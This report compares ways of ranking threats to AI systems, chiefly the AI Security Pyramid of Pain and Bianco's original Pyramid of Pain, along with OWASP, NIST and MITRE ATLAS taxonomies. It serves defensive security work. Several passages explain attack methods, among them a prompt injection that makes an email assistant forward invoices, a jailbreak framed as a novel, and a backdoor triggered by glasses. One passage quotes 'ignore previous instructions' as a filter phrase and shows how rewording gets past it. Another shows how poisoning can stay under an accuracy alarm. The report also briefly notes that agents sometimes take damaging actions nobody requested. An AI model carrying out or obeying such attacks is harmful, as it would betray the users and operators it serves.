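# Ranking threats to AI systems by attacker effort and system impact

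## AI systems, the attacks on them and what grading adds

A threat taxonomy sorts the ways a system can be harmed into classes. A graded threat taxonomy also ranks those classes. This report covers rankings by attacker effort (the time, skill, knowledge, access, equipment and money an attack requires), by impact (the harm a successful attack or a failure does to the system, its users and its owner), or by both. Security teams use the ranking to decide what to assess first. The best-known graded taxonomy for artificial intelligence is the AI Security Pyramid of Pain, which Ward and colleagues adapted in 2024 from a 2013 cybersecurity model. *Offensive Security for AI Systems* (Harguess and Ward, 2025) describes the pyramid as a gradient of attacker effort and system impact, running from data integrity and system performance up to adversaries' tactics, techniques and procedures.

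### The parts an attacker can reach

Security reviews become difficult when people treat "the AI" as one component, according to the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, a guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP). A typical product combines data, one or more models, prompts, retrieval sources, tools and conventional infrastructure, and each gives an attacker a different way in.

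Training data are the examples a model learns from, so anyone who can add to them can influence what it learns. Training produces the model file, which contains the model's parameters, the numbers that turn an input into an output. An attacker who alters the file changes the model's behaviour directly. An attacker who steals it can test other attacks on the copy without being noticed, then use only the ones that work on the live system.

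Many chatbots also draw on a retrieval store, a searchable collection of documents. When a user asks a question, the software finds matching passages and adds them to the model's input with the question, so the model can answer from documents that weren't in its training data, such as a company handbook. The store may include wikis, support tickets, web pages and emails, and outsiders can write some of those.

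The rest of the input is what the user sends and the operator's standing instructions, known as the system prompt. Tools are functions that the model can call, such as one that sends an email. A misled model with tools can take wrong actions as well as write something wrong. The system also relies on ordinary software (web servers, databases, login systems, third-party libraries), and a break-in there can give an attacker direct access to the training data or the model file.

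Few organisations hold all these parts. A company that rents a hosted model leaves the model file and its servers with the supplier, but remains responsible for its own prompts, retrieved documents, tool permissions and monitoring. It may only be able to check the supplier's parts by asking for evidence. Its own parts are also harder to test than ordinary code, because the model's behaviour comes from data instead of written rules and, as Harguess and Ward point out, can vary from one run to the next, so a single clean result proves little.

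### The main attacks

An adversarial input is one that an attacker crafts to make a model err or misbehave. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), mentions the standard example, in which altered images led vision models to read stop signs as speed limit signs. The attacker starts with a normal image and repeatedly makes slight changes that raise the wrong label's score, until the model chooses that label. An attacker who has the model file can calculate which changes will work, while one who doesn't has to infer them from the model's answers. People often cannot see the changes. Vassilev and colleagues call this kind of attack evasion.

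Prompt injection, the form of adversarial input that matters most for language models, is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. It works because the model receives both instructions and content as text through the same channel. Suppose an assistant reads a manager's email, and an attacker sends a message with a line telling the assistant to forward recent invoices to an outside address. When the manager asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant reads that line and forwards the invoices. The OWASP AI Exchange lists three conditions, all of which such a leak needs: attacker-controlled text that reaches the model, access to sensitive data, and a means of sending data out.

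In jailbreaking, the attacker is usually the user, and the target is the model's own safety rules. For example, a chatbot refuses a user's request for working malware, but provides the code when the user presents the request as a scene in a novel. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP defines prompt injection as input from a legitimate user or a malicious actor that alters the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. This definition covers most jailbreaks, but usage varies, so "prompt injection" may include more attacks in one ranking than in another.

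Poisoning means corrupting the data that a model learns from or retrieves. Spam filters were an early target, and Vassilev and colleagues date that work to 2008. A filter that keeps learning from incoming mail also learns from an attacker's mail, and enough of it can shift what the filter treats as spam. An attacker can poison a retrieval store without the model being trained on the false data. One false page in a company wiki can be enough to produce a false answer if the software retrieves it.

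A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. An attacker could plant one in a face-recognition lock by adding training photographs of various people wearing the same unusual glasses, all labelled with an authorised employee's name. The model learns to connect the glasses with the name. It passes ordinary tests because nobody in the test photographs wears those glasses, but it later opens the door to anyone who does. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use.

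Two further attacks extract information from a model. In model extraction, the attacker copies the model's function or parameters by querying it. For example, a competitor sends a paid service many thousands of questions, records the answers, and trains a cheaper model on the pairs. The owner loses the value of the original, and the competitor can use the copy to rehearse other attacks. Membership inference reveals whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The attacker feeds that person's data into the model and looks for high confidence in the output, because models tend to be more confident about examples from their training data. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with one disease, a positive result reveals the person's diagnosis.

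### Failures without an attacker

Many bad outcomes involve no attacker. Drift is a change in a model's performance over time because its data or surroundings change. For example, a model that learned to forecast a shop's sales before the shop moved online will become less accurate, even though nobody has altered the model. Language models also state falsehoods confidently, and agents (models that act through tools) sometimes take damaging actions that nobody requested.

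Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy covers only attacks, so it leaves out such flaws. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers both cybersecurity attacks and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. (NIST's documents now use "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI".) A team can rate drift for impact, but not for the skill or money required, because drift has no attacker. A fall in accuracy may come from either drift or poisoning, and a team cannot tell which from the accuracy figure alone.

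### Taxonomies that sort and taxonomies that rank

A team can use a threat taxonomy to identify the kind of threat it faces. If the taxonomy also ranks threats, the team can put them in order, provided it knows what the ranking measures. The reference works that AI security teams use most differ in whether they rank threats and in what their rankings measure.

NIST's taxonomy, whose current final edition is AI 100-2 of March 2025, classifies attacks without ranking them. Vassilev and colleagues group attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Each class has an identifier, such as NISTAML.01 for availability violations and NISTAML.02 for integrity violations, but the numbers do not indicate rank. They also do not recommend how much risk to tolerate, because that depends on the application.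 Some of the attributes could still help rank attacks by effort. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, while a black-box attack requires little more than being able to query it, and they call black-box attacks the most practical. NIST (2026) released a draft successor on 9 November 2026, open for comment until 18 December. It concentrates on agents and adds an index of attacks on them, but keeps the same kind of hierarchy.

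MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, sorts attacks by what the attacker is trying to do. Its tactics are the attacker's intermediate goals, and its techniques are ways of reaching them. In September 2025 MITRE added a grade called technique maturity. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists the levels as feasible (the technique has worked in research), demonstrated (it has worked in a mock attack or demonstration on a realistic system) and realized (a real adversary has used it in an incident). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) presents a filter on this field as a way to help with prioritising. The field grades the evidence for a technique, not the effort it takes or its impact. A feasible technique may therefore take little effort and do severe damage, even though it ranks below a realized one that took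 a skilled group months and did little damage.

The maturity levels form an ordinal scale, which gives their order but not the distances between them. Demonstrated ranks above feasible and below realized, but the two steps may differ in size. Numbering the levels does not change this. On an ordinal scale from 1 to 5, a 4 is higher than a 2 but not necessarily twice as high. Anyone who adds, averages or multiplies such numbers is assuming distances that the scale does not define.

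OWASP publishes both kinds of taxonomy. Its AI Exchange sorts threats by the stage at which they strike and the impact they have, and treats top-ten lists as a means of raising awareness. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications (LLM stands for large language model) is a ranking outright. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
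3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

Until 2026, the list's order was based on practitioners' judgment. For the new edition, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), which produces the list, tested that judgment against records of real incidents. The security company ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

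The vote and the incident record disagree most about prompt injection, which kept first place. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would not make the list on raw incident counts. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to defend against injection, so few clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but the counts cannot confirm it, because they would also be low if practitioners overrated the threat. The ranking evidently still depends heavily on judgment. For sensitive information disclosure, practitioners' perceptions closely match the incidents, which makes its second place easier to trust.

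The list also mixes attacks with failures. Misinformation needs no attacker, and it is among the leading entries by incident count. Excessive agency, which covers damaging actions by a system with too many functions, too many permissions or too much autonomy, can occur with or without an attacker. The list therefore cannot rank its entries by attacker effort, and a single rank for each entry does not separate how easily something happens from how much harm it does. The ranks are also not specific to any system. Excessive agency, for example, poses little risk to a chatbot with no tools, whatever its place in the list.

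### More tests than time

According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, ATLAS contained 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques as of November 2025. It has kept growing, and MITRE has updated it monthly since the spring of 2026. The research literature is far larger. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,354 works on adversarial machine learning posted to a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

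In a hypothetical case, two testers have four weeks before a launch, or 40 working days between them. If each entry takes half a day to set up, run and write up, they can cover 80 of the 140 entries. If the model's answers vary so much that every test needs repeating, and each entry takes a full day, they can cover 40. Hiring more testers is not an easy solution because, according to Harguess and Ward, the field has few experienced practitioners and few standard methods.

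The OWASP AI Exchange warns that a change to a model, prompt, retrieval source or tool can invalidate evidence from earlier tests, and advises retesting after each change. An agent that chains many tools together can follow more paths than anyone can list in advance, so testers cannot cover every case.

A team can rule out some entries in the catalogue immediately. If its system handles only text, it can ignore attacks on images, and if it trains nothing, it can leave much of the work on training data to its supplier, as long as it checks the supplier's evidence. For most systems, the remaining tests will still take more days than the team has. A team that runs them in catalogue order, or starts with the attacks its members happen to know, may spend its four weeks testing attacks that are hard to carry out and would do little harm, and never reach an easy one that would do a lot.

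## The original Pyramid of Pain

In 2013 the security researcher David Bianco created the Pyramid of Pain, the cybersecurity model that Ward and colleagues adapted. It ranks types of indicators of compromise by how much difficulty it causes an attacker to lose the use of them. An indicator of compromise is an observable trace of an attacker, such as a file hash, an internet address or a pattern of behaviour. Security teams load known indicators into firewalls, antivirus programs and monitoring software, which block the activity or raise an alarm when they find a match.

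Bianco was reacting to a report the security company Mandiant had published that February on a hacking group it called APT1. One appendix listed the group's domain names, and another described the traces left by more than 40 of its tools. Bianco saw people discussing the domain names a lot and the tools very little, and concluded that almost nobody was using indicators well.

He starts from the premise that the purpose of detection is to respond. If defenders respond quickly enough, the attacker can no longer use whatever produced the indicator and has to replace it. An indicator's value therefore depends on how hard that replacement is. It also depends on how quickly defenders respond, because blocking a server that the attacker left a month ago does not hinder the attacker.

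### The six levels

**Hash values** are the bottom level, which Bianco added in a revision. A hash is a short string that software computes from a file's contents. Two different files almost never share one, so a match identifies a malicious file with near certainty. But changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated hash, so the attacker can recover by adding an empty byte to the end of the file, and the malware still runs as before.

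**IP addresses** identify machines on the internet. Almost every attack needs a network connection and so exposes an address, but the attacker can switch to another server or connect through a proxy. Attackers who use the anonymity network Tor may change address often without noticing.

**Domain names** take slightly more work to change than IP addresses, because the attacker has to register a new name, pay for it (perhaps with stolen money) and host it. Bianco considered the difference small because many providers check very little and some charge nothing. He noted that a new name could take a day or two to become visible across the internet.

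**Network and host artefacts** are distinctive traces that an attacker leaves in network traffic or on a machine. Bianco's example is a tool that scans a company's website. Each request includes a User-Agent, a line of text naming the program that sent it, and this tool's User-Agent has a space in the wrong place. If the defender blocks every request with that line, the attacker has to work out how the defender spotted the tool and then fix it. The fix may be trivial, but Bianco thought this was the first level at which a block does the attacker any real harm.

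**Tools** are the programs an attacker brings along. When defenders can recognise a tool in so many ways that small changes no longer hide it, the attacker has to find or write another and learn to use it.

**Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs)** are at the top. They are how an adversary carries out an attack, whatever tools are used. In Pass-the-Hash, for example, an attacker steals the scrambled form of a password from a Windows machine and logs in with it, without learning the password. Several tools can do this, so an attacker who loses one can switch to another. A defender who recognises the technique in the Windows logs catches it whichever tool is used, and the attacker has to learn a different way of working. Bianco thought that attackers who faced this across many of their techniques would have to reinvent themselves or give up.

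### What the order measures

The pyramid ranks types of evidence, not threats. A single phishing intrusion has no one place in the order because it can leave evidence at every level: the attachment's hash, the server's address, the domain name in the link, an odd registry entry, a remote-control tool and the phishing technique itself. Damage does not affect the order. The hash of a program that encrypts a hospital's records is at the bottom, and so is the hash of a program that displays unwanted adverts.

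The effort needed to replace a method also differs from the effort needed to use it. Spearphishing, sending a deceptive email tailored to its recipient, is a TTP and belongs at the top, although someone with little skill can write one in minutes. It ranks there because an attacker who depends on it would have to change a lot if it stopped working. Anyone who borrows the pyramid's shape to rank threats, as Ward and colleagues do for AI, needs a separate argument for the order.

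### Pain, fragility and precision

Ten years after Bianco's post, Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues (2023) restated the model in *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence*, written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. The document, RFC 9424, is informational and not a standard. It describes three properties that change from the bottom of the pyramid to the top. Pain, meaning how hard it is for the attacker to change the indicator, increases. Fragility, meaning how easily the indicator stops working, decreases, and so does precision, meaning how well the indicator picks out malicious activity without flagging innocent activity.

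Pain and fragility are nearly inverses, since an attacker is more likely to change what is easy to change. Bianco's ranking leaves out precision. A hash matches one file, but legitimate software may send the same User-Agent as an attacker's tool because both use a common library. Moving up the pyramid gives defenders longer-lasting detection but also more false alarms, which require better-trained analysts to handle. Paine and colleagues advise collecting indicators at every level and using imprecise ones in combination. They add that the exact trade-offs between pain, fragility and precision still need research.

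They also argue that the lower levels are useful. An attacker may never change a hash, and a defender who ignored it would then miss an easy block. A small manufacturer with no specialist staff can load hashes and addresses into its existing products. Shared indicators were an effective tool for defenders even against APT33, a state-sponsored group.

An indicator's type is only a rough guide to how fragile it is. The hash of a phishing document written for one campaign will probably go out of date sooner than the hash of a reconnaissance tool that the attacker runs later and reuses. The spread of cloud services and virtual private networks has made IP addresses less precise as indicators and less painful for attackers to change.

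The RFC cites counts as of January 2023 from AlienVault, an open community for sharing threat intelligence, as a sign of how much harder the upper levels are to discover.

| Level | What AlienVault counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| TTPs | Groups (combinations of TTPs) | 631 |
| Tools | Malware families | about 27,000 |
| Domain names | Domain names | 64,769,363 |
| IP addresses | IPv4 and IPv6 addresses | 5,439,771 |
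| Hash values | SHA-256 hashes | 5,452,442 |

The counts should shrink towards the top, but domain names have about twelve times as many entries as hashes. Paine and colleagues suggest two contributing causes. Some malware generates new domain names by algorithm, and attackers register names that resemble those of real organisations, so they have a reason to create more whenever defenders seize the old ones. More recent figures are consistent with domain names being cheap and disposable. Help Net Security's *The assembly line behind 1.5 million malicious domains* describes a study of domains flagged between January and May 2026, in which attackers had registered close to nine in ten themselves and taken over the rest.

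Even without the exception, the counts are weak evidence for the pyramid's order. They include only what defenders found and chose to share, and a "group" combines many techniques in one entry. The counts for hashes and IP addresses are also nearly equal.

### From a pyramid to a score

The pyramid ranks types of indicator, but a working detection rule often combines several. In 2023 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, part of MITRE, released a method for scoring such rules by their robustness, the effort an attacker needs to evade them. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) extended the method from activity on Windows machines to network traffic.

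The method places each part of a rule on a grid. The rows, as the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (2025) lists them, run from easiest to hardest to evade:

1. Ephemeral values, such as hashes and file names
2. Features core to a tool the attacker brings, or visible outside the network boundary
3. Features core to a tool already present, or visible inside the boundary
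4. Features core to some ways of carrying out a technique
5. Features core to the technique itself

The columns show where the monitoring data come from. Three cover activity on a machine, at the level of the application (A), user mode (U, where ordinary programs run) and kernel mode (K, where the core of the operating system runs). Monitoring in the kernel is the hardest for an attacker to avoid. Network traffic has two separate columns.

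As a worked example, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense scores a public rule for AdFind, a tool that attackers use to list the users and computers in a Windows network. The rule raises an alert when a program's file name ends in "adfind.exe" and its command line contains one of five terms typical of the tool.

The first step is to choose the rule's column. The rule relies on a field that Sysmon, a Windows monitoring program, records when a new process starts. A user-mode function triggers that record, so the rule goes in column U.

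Next, each part gets a row. The file-name check goes in row 1 because an attacker can defeat it by renaming the file. The command-line terms go in row 2 because they are built into AdFind, and avoiding them means modifying its source code.

The last step combines the scores of the rule's two parts. The rule requires both parts to match, so an attacker only has to defeat one and will choose the easier. The rule therefore gets the lower of the two scores, 1U.

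The rule improves if it instead checks the original file name that Windows programs carry in their header. Renaming the file does not change that name, so the attacker has to recompile the tool or edit its contents directly. Both parts of the rule are then in row 2, and the rule scores 2U.

If a rule raises an alert when either part matches, the attacker has to defeat both, so the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Combining Observables* gives the rule the higher of the two parts' scores. Both scoring methods are safe on an ordinal scale, but averaging is not. It would have given the first AdFind rule 1.5, even though renaming one file defeats it.

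A detection rule in a low row remains weak even with good monitoring data. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *How to Score Resistance to Adversary Evasion Over Time* examines a rule for Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack framework, that looks for the names of channels the software opens between programs. The data come from the kernel, but an attacker can easily change the names, so the rule scores 1K.

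Users of the first release soon asked for fewer false positives, which is the precision problem in RFC 9424. The latest version scores precision as well as robustness. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) presents a calculator that automates this scoring and counts how many known ways of carrying out a technique a set of rules can detect, so rules that detect two of eight ways get 2/8. The calculator takes its robustness and precision values from a dictionary that the project compiled. Automation therefore makes the scores consistent, but it doesn't test whether attackers find a row 2 rule harder to evade than a row 1 rule.

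### How well the order holds

Kabra, Paliwal and Hanawal (2026), in *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG*, attach a recovery time to each level, with artefacts split in two.

| Level | Time for the attacker to recover |
|---|---|
| Hash values | Under an hour |
| IP addresses | 24–48 hours |
| Domain names | Minutes |
| Network artefacts | Days |
| Host artefacts | Days to weeks |
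| Tools | Weeks |
| TTPs | Months |

These values were assigned without measurements, and they contradict the pyramid they are meant to describe. The time given for changing a domain name is minutes, while the time for changing an IP address, one level lower, is a day or two. Bianco ranked domain names as harder to change than IP addresses. Either order can be right, depending on the attacker. An attacker who connects through a proxy service can change address at once, but one whose malware has an address written into its code must edit the malware and perhaps find a new hosting provider.

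The inconsistency has little effect on the paper's main comparison between two ways of using a language model to turn threat reports into detection plans. In its case study, every detection in one plan still worked after all the hashes, addresses and domain names in the report were replaced, compared with 29% in the other plan. The test replaces all three types together, so their order does not affect the result.

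Most measurements are of how long indicators last. IP addresses tend to be short-lived. *A Decade of Mal-Activity Reporting* (2019) found that 97.7% of reports of malicious activity from IP addresses stopped within two weeks. Domain names can be even shorter-lived. *Command & Control* (2014) cites Google research that found a median life of 2.5 hours for domains hosting exploit kits, which attack visitors' browsers.

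Hashes often last longest, although the pyramid implies they should be the most fragile indicators. Tostes, Ventura and colleagues (2023), in *Learning When to Say Goodbye*, studied 892,240 sightings of indicators at a company with more than 300,000 employees and found longer gaps between sightings for hashes than for IP addresses. The SANS Institute's *Adversary-Aware IOC Retention* (2025) found that hashes lasted longer than domain names for each of three state-linked groups. For the Chinese group APT10, hashes lasted a mean of 3,140 days and domain names 591.

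The SANS figures need some caution because the samples were small (66 hashes and 30 domain names for APT10) and the study timed hashes and domains differently. It measured a hash's life from the first to the last time anyone submitted the file to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, but a late submission may come from a researcher examining an old file. The domain figures come from historical internet records. The study left out IP addresses because they changed too quickly.

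A more basic problem with using lifespans to test the pyramid is that an indicator's lifespan depends on whether the attacker has a reason to change it, as well as on how much effort the change takes. Attackers can alter a file in seconds, but may leave it alone for years if nobody blocks it. Long-lived hashes are therefore consistent with Bianco's claim that hashes are easy to change, but they undermine RFC 9424's inference that easily changed indicators are short-lived. A team that deleted old hashes first because they are at the bottom of the pyramid would be making a mistake. In the data from Tostes and colleagues, the first appearances of roughly 30% of the indicators that ever appeared were spread across the whole observation period, some more than a year after the indicator's creation.

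Lifespans also vary too much within each type of indicator for one figure to represent a level. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, found that the servers attackers use to control infected machines lasted 54.8 days on average in 2020, across more than 80 malware families. Censys' *2025 State of the Internet* (2025) put the average for Cobalt Strike servers at 11.2 days and the median at 5.0. The two averages cover different software, so they do not show that lifespans fell.

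Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues come closest to testing Bianco's premise that denying attackers a resource makes them move to another in *Can IOCs Impose Cost?* (2025). They searched a year of traffic records from government networks for indicators from two leading commercial suppliers, comparing activity before and after publication. For 81% of the indicators that appeared in the traffic, the attackers had apparently stopped using the resource before customers received the indicator. After publication, the daily chance of seeing a given indicator fell by 3.2 percentage points, a real but modest effect, and the statistical model explained only 8.2% of the variation.

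The 81% figure may not hold elsewhere. Tostes and colleagues saw only about 9% of their indicators in traffic before the creation date, and Bouwman and colleagues acknowledge this conflict but cannot fully explain it. In any case, the result mostly concerns Bianco's condition that defenders respond quickly. The indicators were also hashes, addresses and domain names, and the pyramid predicts that blocking these causes attackers little pain even when defenders are fast.

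The order of the bottom three levels is therefore unreliable. The scoring method doesn't depend on that order, because its first row merges Bianco's bottom four levels, including artefacts. The wider gap between those levels and the top two is more plausible, since learning a new way to attack should take longer than renting a server. But none of these studies timed attackers replacing a tool or a technique, so the "weeks" and "months" that Kabra and colleagues assign are estimates, and AI coding tools may be shortening the actual times.

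## The AI Security Pyramid of Pain and a rival ordering

Bianco ranked indicators only by how much effort an attacker needs to replace them. Ward, Harguess and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Security Pyramid of Pain*, adapted his model to AI systems and replaced four of his six levels, keeping only tools and TTPs. All six authors worked at Cranium AI, an AI security company, and their diagram's caption marks the pyramid's name as a registered trademark. They wrote for organisations that lack the resources to defend everything, and they wanted to make AI systems "hard targets" that take more time and trouble to attack. They define the pyramid as showing how difficult different types of countermeasure are for adversaries.

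From the base upwards, the layers are:

1. Data integrity
2. AI system performance
3. Adversarial tools
4. Adversarial input detection
5. Data provenance
6. TTPs

### The six layers

Ward and colleagues list defences for each layer. They rarely say what an attacker must do to get past them, but most of this can be inferred from how the defences work.

Data integrity means data and model files are accurate and free of tampering. The defences are validation and cleaning of the data, reliable sources, encryption, access controls, secure storage, hashes and audit trails (logs of who changed what). An attacker who wants to alter a file needs permission to write to it, which usually means a stolen login or help from an insider. If the team compares the file with a hash it recorded earlier, the attacker must also replace the recorded hash, or make the change before the team records it. Validation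 catches impossible or badly formed records, so the attacker also has to write plausible ones, such as a fake product review in good English, which will pass every format check.

AI system performance covers the measurements a team takes of its model. Ward and colleagues list drift monitoring, accuracy and related error measures, regular tests against benchmark data, computing efficiency, and the software that tracks them. Much of this is ordinary maintenance, such as retraining a model whose data have changed, but it is also security work because a fall in accuracy may be the first sign of a break-in. An attacker can avoid notice by keeping the damage narrow. Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions a day and gets 95% right, and an alarm sounds below 93%. An attacker who corrupts 20 correct answers about one company lowers accuracy to 94.8%, too little to trigger the alarm. Backdoors can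 escape notice in the same way, and copying a model by querying it does not change its accuracy.

The third layer concerns the programs that attackers use to produce adversarial images, prompts or poisoned data. Defenders can test their own models with similar programs, and Ward and colleagues name IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolkit, which is available to anyone. They also recommend adversarial training, which means generating adversarial examples and training the model to classify them correctly. To get past this, an attacker needs a tool whose output differs enough from the training examples. That may not take much work, since Ward and colleagues warn that AI has sped up the development of attack tools so much that they are becoming hard to track. Defenders also seldom see the tool, because a program that generates adversarial images can run on the attacker's own computer and only the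 images reach the defender. In a network intrusion, the attacker's program often runs on the victim's machines and leaves a file that defenders can find.

Adversarial input detection deals with inputs that reach the model. The defences include studying known attacks, flagging unusual inputs, rejecting or cleaning inputs that break the expected format, and retesting the model as new attacks appear. An attacker has to produce an input that misleads the model and gets past the filter. How hard that is depends on the kind of input. Hiding an object from a camera means designing a patch, printing it and making it work from different angles and in different light. Someone attacking a language model may only have to rewrite a sentence. If a filter blocks emails that contain "ignore previous instructions", the attacker can send one that asks for a copy of each invoice "for the new accounts procedure".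 In a test that Harguess and Ward describe, a language model refused some requests for criminal advice but partly answered reworded versions. Ward and colleagues mention prompt injection in their abstract, but their specific examples for this layer come from computer vision.

Data provenance is the record of where data or a model came from and what people have done to it since. The listed defences are descriptive tags on each dataset, version control, checks on suppliers, audit trails and blockchain, a shared ledger whose past entries nobody can rewrite unnoticed. Forging an old record is therefore difficult, and an attacker will do better to work through a source the defender already trusts. The attacker could break into a supplier's account, or contribute to a public dataset under a respectable name for several months before adding anything harmful. The provenance record, even on a blockchain,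 will then correctly list the poisoned data as coming from a trusted source.

At the top level, TTPs, Ward and colleagues list threat intelligence, threat modelling, system-specific defences, staff training, incident response plans, and knowledge sharing through projects such as MITRE ATLAS. These are all things an organisation does, whereas Bianco's top level contained attacker techniques such as Pass-the-Hash. Ward and colleagues name no equivalent technique whose loss would hurt someone attacking an AI system.

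For example, if a defender tried to prevent model extraction by blocking any account that sends too many questions, the attacker would open more accounts. The defender could instead look for the pattern of extraction itself, which is thousands of questions spread evenly over everything the model can do, regardless of which accounts send them. The attacker would then have to either give up the method or slow down, mix in ordinary questions and accept a worse copy.

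### Static defences and behaviour-based ones

Ward and colleagues describe the defences at the bottom of the pyramid as reactive and often static. These defences look for fixed signatures and can run automatically, but they go out of date as attackers change their methods. The defences at the top are proactive and look for behaviour. They are harder to build and require more advanced technology and skilled staff, but attackers find it much harder to adapt to them.

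This is a fair summary of Bianco's pyramid, but it fits the new layers badly. An access control does not go out of date when attackers invent a new kind of adversarial image. Performance monitoring, one step above the base, tracks the model's behaviour. A provenance record, one step below the top, is about as static as a defence can be. The contrast works best within the input layer, where a list of banned phrases is static and a check for unusual activity is behavioural. But because both defences are in the same layer, the contrast does not help rank that layer against the others.

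Ward and colleagues report no experiment and do not estimate what any defence costs to run or what an attacker would spend to beat it. Other researchers have measured the cost of some attacks on AI systems. The ordering should carry about as much weight as any proposal by experienced practitioners.

### What the adaptation changed

Hashes are in the bottom layer of both pyramids, but they are used differently. They are the weakest indicator in Bianco's model because they identify known bad files, and changing one byte lets malware evade detection. The AI version uses them to identify known good files, which makes them a strong control because even a one-byte change is detected. OWASP's *Development-time threats* advises teams to use hashes this way, by recording checksums of the approved model weights after training and comparing them before deployment and at each update.

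A matching hash proves only that the file is the one the team approved, and the team may have approved a bad file. If it downloads a model that contains a backdoor and then records the hash, every later check will pass. Hashes also don't suit data that people are supposed to change, such as a company wiki that feeds a retrieval store. Every honest edit produces a new hash, so a mismatch is little evidence of tampering. For a finished model file, though, an attacker has to change the recorded hash as well as the file to pass the check. How difficult that is depends partly on whether the team keeps both in the same place.

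The base of the pyramid also means something different in the AI version. Ward and colleagues call data integrity the foundation because everything an AI system does depends on its data. The base of Bianco's pyramid is the level at which a defender's success bothers the attacker least, and the higher levels don't depend on it. Someone who thinks the higher levels of the AI pyramid rest on the base will start work there, while someone who reads it as Bianco's ranking will want to move up as soon as possible. The text supports both readings, since Ward and colleagues call the base crucial but also say that defences there can quickly become obsolete. Their introduction also differs from the order they go on to present, because it associates the base with system monitoring and puts data integrity in the middle tiers.

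A larger problem is that the layers are different kinds of thing. Bianco ranked only traces of attackers. The AI pyramid ranks two properties of the defender's system (integrity and performance), the attacker's tools, a defence against the attacker's inputs, a record-keeping control and, at the top, the attacker's methods. A single poisoning attack can involve almost all of these. The attacker may use a tool to generate the data, which damages the integrity of the training set, lowers the model's accuracy and exposes a gap in the provenance records. Poisoning is also one of the methods in the top layer. Phishing spans Bianco's levels too, which does no harm in a ranking of evidence, but a team that wants to rank poisoning against prompt injection needs one position for each.

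Integrity and provenance overlap the most, even though they are four layers apart. A provenance record is one way a team establishes that its data are intact. Audit trails appear in both layers, partly to track where data came from in the integrity layer and partly to protect integrity in the provenance layer. A company that installs one logging system could therefore claim both a basic defence and an advanced one.

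In 2025 Harguess and Ward, two of the original authors, redescribed the pyramid as a gradient of "attacker effort and system impact" across classes of threat. The original definition concerned countermeasures and the difficulty they cause attackers, whereas the new one concerns threats and adds impact. A single order can represent both effort and impact only if they rise together from layer to layer, and they may not. According to Harguess and Ward, compromising the data or the model's parameters can undermine the defences downstream, which would put the base among the layers with the highest impact.

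Effort does not clearly rise from the base either. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), ordinary cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical adversarial attacks if the attacker has the necessary access. An attacker already inside the company's servers may be able to overwrite a model file in minutes, which makes the base the easy layer for them. An outsider may need weeks to reach the same file but can try a prompt injection immediately through the public chat window. The order of the first and fourth layers therefore depends on what access the attacker starts with.

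### The Security Pyramid of pAIn

A blog post called *The Security Pyramid of pAIn* adapts Bianco's model in another way. It circulates in a reposted copy that gives no author or date. The idea was probably in circulation by January 2025, when Elias (2025), in *The Pyramid Framework for AI Cybersecyrity Infrastructure*, recommended a tiered "Security Pyramid of AI" without crediting anyone for it. The post has five layers, each with a grade of pain. From the base upwards, they are:

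1. Manipulation of model outputs (low)
2. Data poisoning (moderate)
3. Model evasion or bypass (moderate to high)
4. Model theft or reverse engineering (high to severe)
5. AI supply-chain attacks (severe)

The post also discusses model inversion, the extraction of sensitive information from a model. It covers this under the third heading without grading it separately, but describes it as more sophisticated than evasion, so it fits most naturally between evasion and theft. The post's example is what most researchers call membership inference.

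Every layer here is an attack, which makes this pyramid more consistent than the one from Ward and colleagues. The pain is mostly the defender's, whereas in Bianco's model it is the attacker's. Output manipulation is at the bottom because defenders can spot odd outputs and retrain the model. Poisoning is higher because cleaning the data and retraining take more work. Evasion gets a grade of moderate to high even though, according to the post, attackers need only minimal changes to evade a detector. That would be a reason to put it near the bottom of a scale of attacker effort. *Microsoft Researchers Identify 8 Core Security Lessons for AI*, a follow-up post, describes the pyramid as an illustration of increasing difficulty in mitigation, which confirms this reading.

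The order is also based on severity. The original post claims that the complexity and impact of attacks "grow exponentially" towards the top, but it gives no figures for either. This order has the same problem as the 2025 restatement of the other pyramid, because a threat that is hard to fix may still do little damage.

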